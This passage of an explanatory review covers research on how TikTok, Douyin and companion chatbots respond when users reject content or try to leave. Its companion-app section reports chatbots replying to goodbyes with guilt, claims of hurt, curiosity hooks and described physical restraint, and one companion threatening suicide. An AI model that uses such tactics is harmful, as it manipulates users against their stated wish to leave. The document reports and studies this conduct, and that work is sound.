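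An audit also assumes that real users get the same product as the test accounts. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, which alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users a version of its "Algo Refresh" reset that did nothing. TikTok rejects the allegations. In Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026), a spokesperson says the company regularly tests features to see how they work in practice. If a platform did give some users a reset that did nothing, an audit with only a handful of test accounts could easily miss it.

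### Building up an interest and rejecting it

Kaplan and colleagues ran their audit in March and April 2025, with cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. Each of its three phases lasted 200 videos.

In phase 1, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in TikTok's main feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. A comparison account skipped everything.

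| Topic | Videos on the topic, account that watched them | Videos on the topic, account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 of 200 | 17 of 200 |
| Fitness | 76 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Sports betting | 89 of 200 | 3 of 200 |

A language model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, classified each video as on-topic or off-topic based on the video's description, hashtags and similar information. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that human raters identified, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

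Phase 2 tested rejection. In a preliminary test with cooking only, the researchers made six clones of the phase 1 account and gave two of them each of three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Cooking videos | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking | 122 of 400 | 30.5% |
| Skipped cooking | 64 of 400 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" on cooking | 19 of 400 | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the amount of cooking content, and the button cut it by 84 per cent, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The two accounts that used the button saw only 19 cooking videos between them, so each could have pressed it only about ten times.

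Kaplan and colleagues then ran phases 2 and 3 five times for each topic. In all 15 runs, both kinds of rejection made the feed show less of the topic over time. Pressing the button reduced it significantly more than skipping in ten runs, with no clear difference in the other five.

This comparison may underestimate the button's effect, because the accounts that used it watched each video first, and watching signals interest. Someone who presses the button after one second might get rid of a topic faster.

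### Watching the topic again

In phase 3, some accounts kept rejecting the topic, while others with the same history up to that point went back to watching it, as they had in phase 1. Kaplan and colleagues call it a "relapse" if an account that went back to watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that kept rejecting them.

Here, "relapse" describes the contents of a feed, whereas in addiction medicine it means a person's return to drug use or gambling. The researchers programmed the accounts to start watching again, so the result doesn't show whether a person would.

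| Topic | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| All topics | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

Using the button earlier seems to have made the topic less likely to return, but there were only 15 runs. If the button were no better than skipping at preventing a return, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. All five runs on a topic also started from the same phase 1 history, so they show how much TikTok's recommendations vary from day to day but not between users.

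The topic may have returned even in the runs without a "relapse". If an account that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 videos on it in phase 3, its twin would have had to see about 25 for the difference to count as a relapse.

In the study, the accounts that stopped pressing TikTok's "Not Interested" button went on watching every video they recognised as being on the topic. No account stopped pressing the button and skipped the videos instead, so the study doesn't show whether the effect of a rejection fades when the user doesn't watch them. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) therefore describes the result too broadly when it says that topics reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. Kaplan told the same outlet that the button is generally better than swiping and that people should use it.

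The study also lacks a comparison that would show whether TikTok retained the old interest. TikTok might have kept it, much as the rats trained with cocaine kept what they had learned despite extinction. Or it might have learned the interest from scratch in phase 3, since in phase 1 it had learned new accounts' interests within 200 videos, with some help from a search. To find out, researchers could have a new account start watching cooking videos at the same time as the account that had once rejected them. If recommendations for cooking videos increased faster on the old account, TikTok had retained the earlier interest.

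### Why users report a less responsive feed

Many people say that rejecting content doesn't stop a feed from showing it. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they had tried to get rid of, often with little success. One had deleted her account after failing to remove videos about perfect lifestyles. In preliminary findings in November 2026, the European Commission also criticised the button TikTok users press to reject a video, according to Brejlová's *TikTok vtahuje uživatele do králičích nor, říká Evropská komise*.

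Vera and Ghosh recruited people who had unwanted videos to describe, so their interviews cannot show how common the problem is. A common theory among their participants was that a single search could fill a feed for weeks. Kaplan and colleagues could not test this in their cloning study, because their method copied the videos an account had watched in its feed but not its searches.

The most popular tactic was to scroll away quickly. Nine of the 14 did this, and they stressed the importance of speed. Speed may matter less than they think, since researchers who had studied real users' data said in an interview published by the University of Washington (2024) that scrolling past a video faster did not seem to affect TikTok's recommendations as much as other behaviour. The cloning study doesn't contradict this, because it compared skipping with watching in full, not fast skips with slow ones.

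Mixed signals, such as skipping some videos on a topic but finishing others, could explain more of the complaints. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American users. For each video on a topic, the Post counted how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were on the same topic. It then compared the counts for videos that users had watched almost to the end with the counts for those they had skipped. On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel out the effect of one full view for cats or politics, and 2.2 for mental health.

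TikTok called the method incomplete, and the figures need caution because users choose what to skip. A week of dramatic news, for example, could increase both the supply of political videos and people's willingness to watch them. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that mental health videos may persist in feeds because users want to see them only some of the time. By the Post's figures, someone who watches one video about her ADHD and skips the next two roughly cancels out the effect of the first. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did not mix watching and skipping in this way.

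### Liking, watching and the limits of one action

The cloning study found large effects from about ten presses of a button, but *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from a single like in the TikTok histories of 100 real users. The study used an AI model to convert the content of about 2.65 million videos into lists of numbers, to measure how different any two videos were. For example, two clips about video games were 28 points apart, while one of those clips and a concert video were 58 apart.

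The videos after a like resembled the liked video less than those before it, whereas they should have resembled it more if the like had changed the feed at once. The 10 videos after a like were on average 4.6 points further from the liked video than the 10 before it. With 100 videos on each side, the gap shrank to 0.35 points. Shares gave much the same result.

Masood and colleagues conclude that likes and shares have little effect on what the feed shows next. Their data fit this conclusion, but people may tend to like a video after a run of similar ones. The run would then end by chance soon after the like, which could hide a real effect. A controlled test would compare two accounts with identical histories, only one of which liked the video.

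They also found that people's interests change a great deal from day to day. Users spent about half of each day's viewing time on their five main types of video, but on average four of those five were different the next day. A topic can therefore fade from a feed even if the user never rejects it. This doesn't undermine the preliminary cooking test, because its cloned accounts that kept watching would have drifted in the same way. But a user who presses "Not Interested" on Monday and sees less cooking on Tuesday can't tell whether the button caused the change.

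### How long an audit stays true

Mosnar and colleagues show how quickly findings about TikTok can go out of date. In early 2025 they spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier audits, published in 2022 and 2024. The published code for one audit was missing essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. TikTok had changed the structure of its pages, and about a quarter of what their accounts saw was now advertising. TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the audit and another 15 afterwards.

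Earlier audits found that following someone influenced TikTok's recommendations most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or it may have failed to record some of the actions in the newer audit. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, although the record of watched videos was nearly complete. The same happened to ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app were recorded correctly. An audit done through the website could therefore conclude that an action has no influence when TikTok simply never recorded it.

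The apparent effect of location also depended on how similarity was measured. Location looked decisive by a strict measure of shared hashtags, under which accounts in the United States had 25 to 38 per cent in common with each other and roughly a tenth of that with most accounts abroad. It looked fairly minor by a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if any of their hashtags matched. That measure gave 80 to 90 per cent within the United States and about 65 per cent for the others.

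Kaplan and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the mobile app, judging videos by more than hashtags and repeating each test five times. However, they ran all the repetitions within a few weeks, and cloning relies on undocumented parts of TikTok's systems that the company could change at any time. Their general finding that consistent rejection makes a topic less common in the feed is likely to hold up better than exact figures such as 4.75 per cent.

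### What this means for someone avoiding a topic

In all 15 runs, the feed showed less of the rejected topic. This counts against the idea that the feed works against its users. If TikTok responded to rejection by pushing a topic harder, accounts that skipped cooking videos should have been shown at least as much cooking as before.

But a user can get rid of a topic without getting away from the app. A company that wants people to watch more has good reason to remove videos they dislike. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports interviews in which 21 participants said they used "Not Interested". One participant said that pressing it many times made the feed more diverse and encouraged people to spend more time on the platform. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts always scrolled through 200 videos, so their audit could not have detected whether the videos that replaced cooking would have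 kept a real person watching for longer.

The quick return of a topic matters most to someone who is avoiding a trigger. Suppose a man has given up betting on football. A fixed feed that sent everyone the same random mixture might contain about three betting videos in every 200, as the comparison account's did in phase 1, and the number would stay the same whether he skipped them or watched them. TikTok's feed adapts, so rejecting them can keep the number low, but if he watches a few on a bad night, he may start to get many more.

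Sports betting returned less often than the other topics in the audit, which is mildly reassuring. This may be partly because TikTok restricts gambling content, and an account can resume watching a topic only if the feed still offers some of it. But rarity cannot fully explain the difference, because the comparison account saw as few fitness videos as betting videos, and fitness still returned in four of five runs after skipping.

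The danger may be greater for other topics, such as mental illness and suicide. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that videos about her symptoms were harming her recovery and that clicking "not interested" no longer seemed to work. In an audit with Amnesty International in France, also covered by Northeastern Global News, accounts that only watched and skipped videos were shown sad content and then videos related to suicide.

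For most users and most topics, it is useful for rejected content to return quickly. Someone tired of baking content in March may want it back in December and would find it tedious to cancel an old rejection first. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, proposes letting users specify which kind of rejection they mean. The feed could revise a request to see less of something based on the user's later behaviour, but a request to pause a topic for a month, or to exclude it until further notice, would hold even if the user read a related article in the meantime.

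Existing controls do not let users permanently exclude a topic. Since October 2026, Facebook has let people describe in their own words what they want to see, but it combines these instructions with other signals. TikTok says its topic settings do not remove a subject entirely. With a lasting exclusion, the feed would stop adapting to what a user watches on that topic, so the man who had quit betting could watch a betting video on a bad night without getting more of them the next day.

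## What happens when users try to stop

Users who reject a topic in their feed usually stay in the app. Two groups of researchers have studied users who are closer to leaving. One tested videos that urged people on a short-video platform to go to bed, and the other examined how companion chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. Both found that people stayed longer, but for different reasons.

### A campaign to send people to bed

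In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record video reminders that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the videos lasted less than 30 seconds, and the celebrities spoke to viewers as if to a friend. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, describes the randomised trial that the platform built into the campaign.

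The platform ranks videos by a personal score, which depends on the user's past behaviour, the video and circumstances such as the time of day. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the scores of the reminders for users in the treatment group:

score = usual score + b, until the user gets her first reminder

The platform has not revealed the size of the boost, b. The boost made a reminder more likely to be chosen over other videos for the feed, but did not guarantee that it would appear. Each person got at most one boosted video in eight days, during which the platform showed the average user about 3,200 videos.

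The trial ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned a tenth of its registered users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, and Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each. In the treatment group, 18.5 per cent got at least one reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent in the control group, where a reminder's usual score could still be high enough to put it in a feed.

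During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75 per cent more time in the app than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 per cent more in total. For a user who spends the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day in the app, the total increase would be a little over two minutes a day.

These figures cover everyone in the treatment group, though most of them never got a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that among those who got one because of the boost, total use rose by 13.5 per cent and late-night use by 93 per cent. The second figure is probably too high, because it compares the increase with the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the trial. People who got a boosted reminder were already watching after 1 a.m., so their usual late-night use was presumably well above average.

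The effect outlasted the campaign. Late-night use in the treatment group was 6.9 per cent higher in the week after it ended and still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The reminders may have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the trial, the treatment group spent slightly less time on it at night than the control group. But this result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1).

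### How a reminder could retrain the feed

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". A recommender can underestimate a user's interest in celebrity videos because it seldom shows her any. The reminder put a celebrity the algorithm would not have chosen in her feed. Her response gave the algorithm new evidence, and it then recommended more celebrity videos.

In their model, the system combines its old estimate of her taste with what her recent behaviour shows. Without random noise, the rule is:

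new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

The weight ω (omega) is larger when a user's behaviour is more informative. Changing the feed has drawbacks, so the system changes it only if its estimate moves by more than a threshold. Suppose celebrity videos would ideally make up 10 per cent of her feed, but the system's estimate is 2 per cent and the threshold is 2 percentage points. If her everyday viewing has a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves by only 0.8 points and her feed stays the same. If her response to the reminder raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate moves by 4 points, and celebrity videos rise to 6 per cent of her feed.

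On this account, the system began recommending something the user liked but had rarely been shown; it did not detect and overcome a wish to stop. The model has no variable for whether the user wants to sleep, and a celebrity talking about soup might have had the same effect.

Luo and colleagues tested this against simpler explanations. The effect lasted for weeks after the boost ended, and the feeds shifted towards categories that celebrity fans also tend to get, such as games and anime, and away from others, such as books and cars. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the treatment group's recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 per cent lower. If the reminders had worked only because they were new, the effect should have faded soon after the boost ended, and other kinds of video should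 have been largely unaffected.

The reminders could also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If they had, people should have become especially willing to play videos related to celebrities. To test this, the researchers separated what the platform recommended from how often people played what it recommended. People played a larger share of their recommendations in almost every category, but the increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content (p = 0.23). The change in what the platform recommended was clearly related to that closeness (p < 0.001). Live-stream viewing did not change. The boosted recommender does not select live streams, so this result makes it less likely that the reminders simply made people fonder of the app.

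These tests make novelty an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence that a discovered taste for celebrities caused the extra viewing. After the campaign, the treatment group got 2.1 per cent more celebrity videos a day than the control group. If the whole increase came from people who got a reminder because of the boost, each of them got about one extra celebrity video a day, on top of the usual eight. By the same calculation, each got about seven extra gaming videos.

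Late viewing could also have caused the new mix of videos, rather than resulted from it. The ranking takes the time of day into account, so anyone who stayed up later, for whatever reason, might have been shown more games and anime. Luo and colleagues expected the biggest changes among people who had previously been shown a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

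A more direct test would show reminders to two groups but exclude one group's responses from the algorithm's training data. If late-night use rose for weeks in both groups, the algorithm's learning from those responses could not be the main reason. A third group could get a celebrity video that did not mention sleep, to show whether the sleep message itself had any effect.

The trial did not measure sleep or harm, or establish whether anyone had meant to go to bed. Some people may have liked the better recommendations, while others may have lost sleep they needed. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover users' hidden tastes, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a sleep reminder.

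### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A platform cannot tell whether someone watching videos at 2 a.m. means to go to bed, but a user who types "I'm going to head off now" to a chatbot leaves much less doubt. Companion apps offer an AI character that talks with users as a friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more the longer people use them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these characters say when a user tries to leave.

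The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app. Among longer conversations, the share was sometimes more than half.

They then audited six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot before sending a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether the reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative. The chatbots' replies were real, but software sent the goodbyes that the paper's abstract calls "1,200 real farewells".

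| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The latest version of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* puts the overall share at 37.4 per cent, excluding Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent. An earlier version gave 43 per cent, according to Haebom's online summary of the paper.

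About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Friends say this too, and some readers may not consider it manipulation. Without this category, about a quarter of the replies across the five apps would still count as manipulative. Other characters claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, promised something interesting or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

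### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments, with about 3,450 American adults in total (3,300 in the abstract), to test whether such replies keep people talking. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. The researchers then told them to choose a goodbye message, and Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

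In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly colder in this experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time in the chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
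| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The promise of "one more thing" worked best and produced the paper's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages after the goodbye. People who got this reply stayed 82 seconds longer and sent 3.37 more messages on average than those who got a neutral goodbye. That difference in messages is more than 14 times the neutral group's average of 0.23, mainly because hardly anyone replies to a neutral goodbye.

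People who got the "one more thing" reply stayed because they were curious. In a separate experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked equally well after a 5-minute conversation and a 15-minute one, so it did not depend on a long relationship. People who saw it rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

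Anger also helped to explain why, in the first experiment, all five replies led people to send more messages and write more words, but it did not explain why they stayed longer. Angry people tended to send quick objections, such as "Are you threatening me?" Guilt explained none of the increase, although several of the replies seem designed to make people feel guilty. The evidence on emotions is weaker than the evidence on behaviour, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended, and what happened after they said goodbye could have affected their ratings.

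Much of the extra conversation consisted of further attempts to leave, though a company that counts messages as engagement would count it as a success. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three-quarters the person said again that they wanted to go. In 43 per cent, the person answered politely. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

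Participants had met Jessie only minutes earlier, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave. But she might also have heard the companion promise "one more thing" many times. If what follows is usually dull, the prediction-error rule implies that she will learn to expect little from the promise, and it should become less effective at keeping her there. An app could delay this by switching between tactics, much as a feed can rotate its videos.

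### The backlash, and the tactic that escapes it

People rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but only three of them made people more inclined to stop using the app. Claims of being hurt and descriptions of physical restraint provoked the strongest reactions and made people more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest but caused no measurable backlash. People were reacting to an imaginary app, so the results do not show how many real users would leave.

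Noticing the manipulation may help people resist it. De Freitas (2026), in a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. But according to Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), people are not very good at detecting manipulation that appeals to their curiosity.

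A company could end up using the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing", without intending to manipulate anyone. This could happen if it removed the replies that drew complaints and kept those that made conversations longer. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised app makers to consider whether to keep using such tactics, or at least to use only some of them. Keeping only some could make commercial sense, but it might leave users with the tactic they are least likely to notice.

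### Evidence from longer relationships

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. These people had far more to lose than the participants who met Jessie, so the study supports the idea that the problem exists outside the laboratory. It cannot show how common such behaviour is, and users' accounts cannot establish the study's conclusion that companies designed their companions to behave this way.

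*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that points in the other direction. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Word games do not plead with users to stay, so a habit can form without pleading. However, the researchers assigned people to the companion, and those who seek one out because they are lonely may respond differently.

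A Replika spokesperson told Wired in 2025 that the company designs its companion to let users log off easily and encourages breaks. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which nearly a third of Replika's replies were manipulative, although the company may have changed the app since. Character.ai's replies may also change under a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and in December named a buyer for its consumer platform, which will keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

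### Learned from one user, learned from many or written in advance

A system's response to someone who is leaving may be scripted, learned from many users, or based on what the system has learned about that person. Only the last makes the system an adaptive source. A slot machine that played a sad tune whenever anyone cashed out would still be a fixed source.

In the sleep trial, people wrote the reminders, and the rule for boosting them was the same for everyone in the treatment group. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender system learned the later changes to the feed mostly from each user's own viewing, though the platform also pools data across users. In that case, the feed adapted to users' taste for certain videos rather than to their resistance.

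The replies in the companion-app audit can't have come from learning how a particular user reacts to goodbyes. The researchers started each conversation afresh, on a new account where necessary, and said goodbye after only four exchanges. Replika also had hardly any time to learn what would bring back Claire Boine, a researcher who tried it. She told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded the app, it sent her a message saying "I miss you" and offering a selfie.

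De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from developers' instructions or from training. If a company trained its model to prolong conversations, the model could have learned from millions of users that pleading works. But language models also learn from novels and chat logs, in which people often object to being left. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, and one written as a jealous boyfriend may beg people to stay because that is his role.

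Flourish showed no such manipulation, so a companion app can let users leave without it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that the manipulation is a "design choice", but the other companies may never have chosen these replies. They may just not have checked what their characters say when a conversation ends.

An audit could test whether companion apps adapt to individuals. Researchers could open many pairs of accounts with the same character and say goodbye on every account each evening for a month. On one account in each pair, they would stay whenever the character made them curious and leave at once whenever it pleaded. On the other, they would do the opposite. If the first accounts came to get more promises of "one more thing" and the second more pleading, by more than chance would explain, the app would be learning how to keep each user.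 The closest published example of such learning is Douyin's system for timing notifications.

How a company can fix a reply also depends on where the reply came from. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which gives design advice on teenagers' companion chatbots, recommends letting conversations end naturally, without jealousy or distress from the chatbot. If a chatbot pleads with users to stay because its developers instructed it to, the developers can delete that instruction. If it learned to plead because it was rewarded for long conversations, an instruction to stop pleading might only lead it to try something subtler, such as a promise of "one more thing", unless the company also changed the reward.

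## What changes when personalisation is switched off

Several research teams have tested the effects of personalisation directly by asking volunteers on TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese version, to turn off personalised recommendations or log out for a week or more. Most of these trials are public only as abstracts or registrations (database entries that describe a study's plan), so few exact figures are available.

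### Four weeks on Douyin

In 2022, economists from Peking University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison randomly assigned Douyin users in China to three groups. One group used the app as usual, one switched off personalisation for four weeks, and one gave up Douyin altogether. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) describes a planned sample of 75 people per group, drawn from universities and the general population.

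The results come from an abstract, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which compares both treated groups with the people who carried on as usual:

| | Gave up personalisation | Gave up Douyin |
|---|---|---|
| Douyin use afterwards | Lower | No significant change |
| Self-rated efficiency at work or study | Higher | Not reported |
| Attitude to Douyin | More negative | Not reported |
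| Mental health | Not reported | Worse |
| Cognitive ability and political polarisation | No change | No change |

The abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't say how many people kept to the rules.

Oddly, four weeks without Douyin had no clear effect on later use, while four weeks of Douyin without personalisation did. The prediction-error rule may explain this. Suppose a user expects 10 points from opening the app, gets only 6 without personalisation and corrects 20 per cent of the error each time. After ten visits, she expects about 6.4 points. Someone who stays away still expects 10, just as a smoker who abstains never finds out what an unrewarding cigarette is like. But the rule also implies that the effect should wear off. Ten visits after personalisation returns, the first user's expectation is back up to 9.6. A lasting drop would need another cause, such as a new evening habit.

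Douyin's record of a user's tastes might also have gone out of date while she was logged out, making its recommendations worse when she came back. But the people who gave up the app had been away just as long, and their use did not clearly fall.

The difference between the groups may be partly chance. With 75 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.46 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect where it found "no significant change". The abstract doesn't report whether the two treated groups differed significantly from each other. The team listed seven main outcomes for each of two treatments, making 14 comparisons. If neither treatment did anything and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about an even chance of at least one "significant" result. The team registered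 the trial on 24 July 2022, four weeks after the treatment ended, so the registration offers little protection against choosing outcomes afterwards.

The treatment also removed more than personalisation. The abstract describes it as deactivating the personalisation system, but according to the registration, participants logged out of their accounts. They presumably lost easy access to friends' messages and the people they follow, which could make the app less attractive whatever the algorithm does.

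### The repeat trial

The same researchers began a larger trial in December 2024. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, planned for 750 people, again in three groups, with 250 in each, enough to detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations.

*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, an analysis plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes how the study monitors and rewards compliance. Participants let the researchers see when their Douyin accounts were last online, and a program checks the treated groups' accounts eight times a day. All participants also upload weekly screenshots of their screen time, which would show any Douyin use without an account. People in the two treated groups earn an extra 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) for each week they follow the rules.

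The screenshots also show time in other short-video apps, so the researchers can tell whether someone who used Douyin less had cut down or just switched to a rival. They planned to follow everyone for another four weeks and ask whether Douyin's recommendations had got worse after the first month, which would help test whether the app's record of users had gone out of date.

The treatment ended on 5 January 2025 and the trial was due to finish on 2 February. The registry still lists it as ongoing and has no results, so the 2022 findings remain unconfirmed.

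Even if switching off personalisation helps, people may not keep it off. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function*, registered a pilot with 1,200 Douyin users to test whether telling them the benefits of switching off personalisation persuades them to do it. They expect some users to turn it back on, and plan to ask about possible reasons, including present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Only the registration is available for this trial, too.

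### One or two weeks on TikTok

TikTok announced in August 2023 that users in the European Union would be able to turn off personalisation. Tubefilter (2023) reported that those who did would see popular videos in their main feed instead. Unlike logging out of Douyin, this keeps the user logged in.

Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, tested the effects of turning off TikTok's personalisation in a two-week field experiment with 612 people. According to their published summary, turning it off significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. People also felt that the algorithm responded less to their preferences. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, those who saw TikTok as more responsive tended to feel better emotionally.

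An earlier conference abstract, SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), describes what appears to be the same trial, with 700 users in two groups. If so, about an eighth of them are missing from the later analysis. That would be a problem if the people who found the unpersonalised feed hardest to bear were the most likely to drop out.

Problematic use is a closer measure of dependence than minutes spent on the app, but the summary gives no effect size for the fall in problematic use. Participants also knew which feed they had, so some may have reported better control because they expected to have it. If the trial used one of the usual scales, which partly measure enthusiasm, a duller feed could lower the score just by making people think about TikTok less. Separate results for withdrawal, conflict and relapse would be more informative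 than the total score.

In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter followed 88 TikTok users through one week with the normal feed and one with a less personalised feed, using daily surveys and screenshots of actual use. With the less personalised feed, people opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less.

Everyone in this study had the normal feed first, and no group kept it for both weeks. Answering daily questions about TikTok for two weeks might by itself make people cut down. A fairer version would give half the participants the less personalised feed first.

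### Does a personalised feed make people impatient?

Being unable to stop is partly choosing a small reward now over a larger one later. Gong, Li and Zhang tested whether personalised short videos affect patience with money in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* (2025). Their registration describes two experiments at Chinese universities. In the laboratory, about 300 students were to watch short videos for a fixed time, half with algorithmic recommendations turned off, and then answer questions about patience. In the field, about 200 students were to take part for four weeks, a third with recommendations off.

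Tests of this kind ask people to divide money between an earlier and a later date, with a bonus for waiting. In an example from the analysis plan for the second Douyin trial, a participant imagines getting 10,000 yuan today and decides how much to leave for a year in return for 10 per cent more. The participant then makes the same choice about money due in one year that could be left until year two. Someone who would leave 3,000 yuan in the first case and 6,000 in the second is less patient about money available today than about money due later, as one would expect of a person who always plans to go to bed earlier tomorrow.

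Gong and colleagues report that men became more patient when recommendations were turned off, but women did not. Li's talk abstract, *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, also reports no significant change for women. Neither abstract gives the size of the effect. If half the field participants were men, only about 33 men had their recommendations turned off. A clear result for men and an unclear one for women also doesn't establish that the two groups differ, which would require a direct test. The team registered its outcomes, including the comparison by gender, two years after it had finished collecting data.

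The researchers attribute the difference to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. If they are right, a fixed feed of equally stimulating videos might make men just as impatient, and the videos would matter more than the feed's ability to adapt.

### A less adaptive feed is also a worse one

A weakness of all these trials is that switching off personalisation also makes the feed duller, as the fall in enjoyment in Dekker and colleagues' study suggests, and people may use it less for that reason alone. The trials support the claim that personalisation increases use, but they cannot show how much of the increase, if any, comes from adaptation to resistance.

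Someone who just wants to spend less time on TikTok may not mind a duller feed if it helps her stop, and she loses nothing by trying it. But many people want to change what they watch. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change how they used the site or planned to within a month. About a third of the goals people gave were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and less comedy. A feed of whatever is popular would be a poor fit for people who want different videos.

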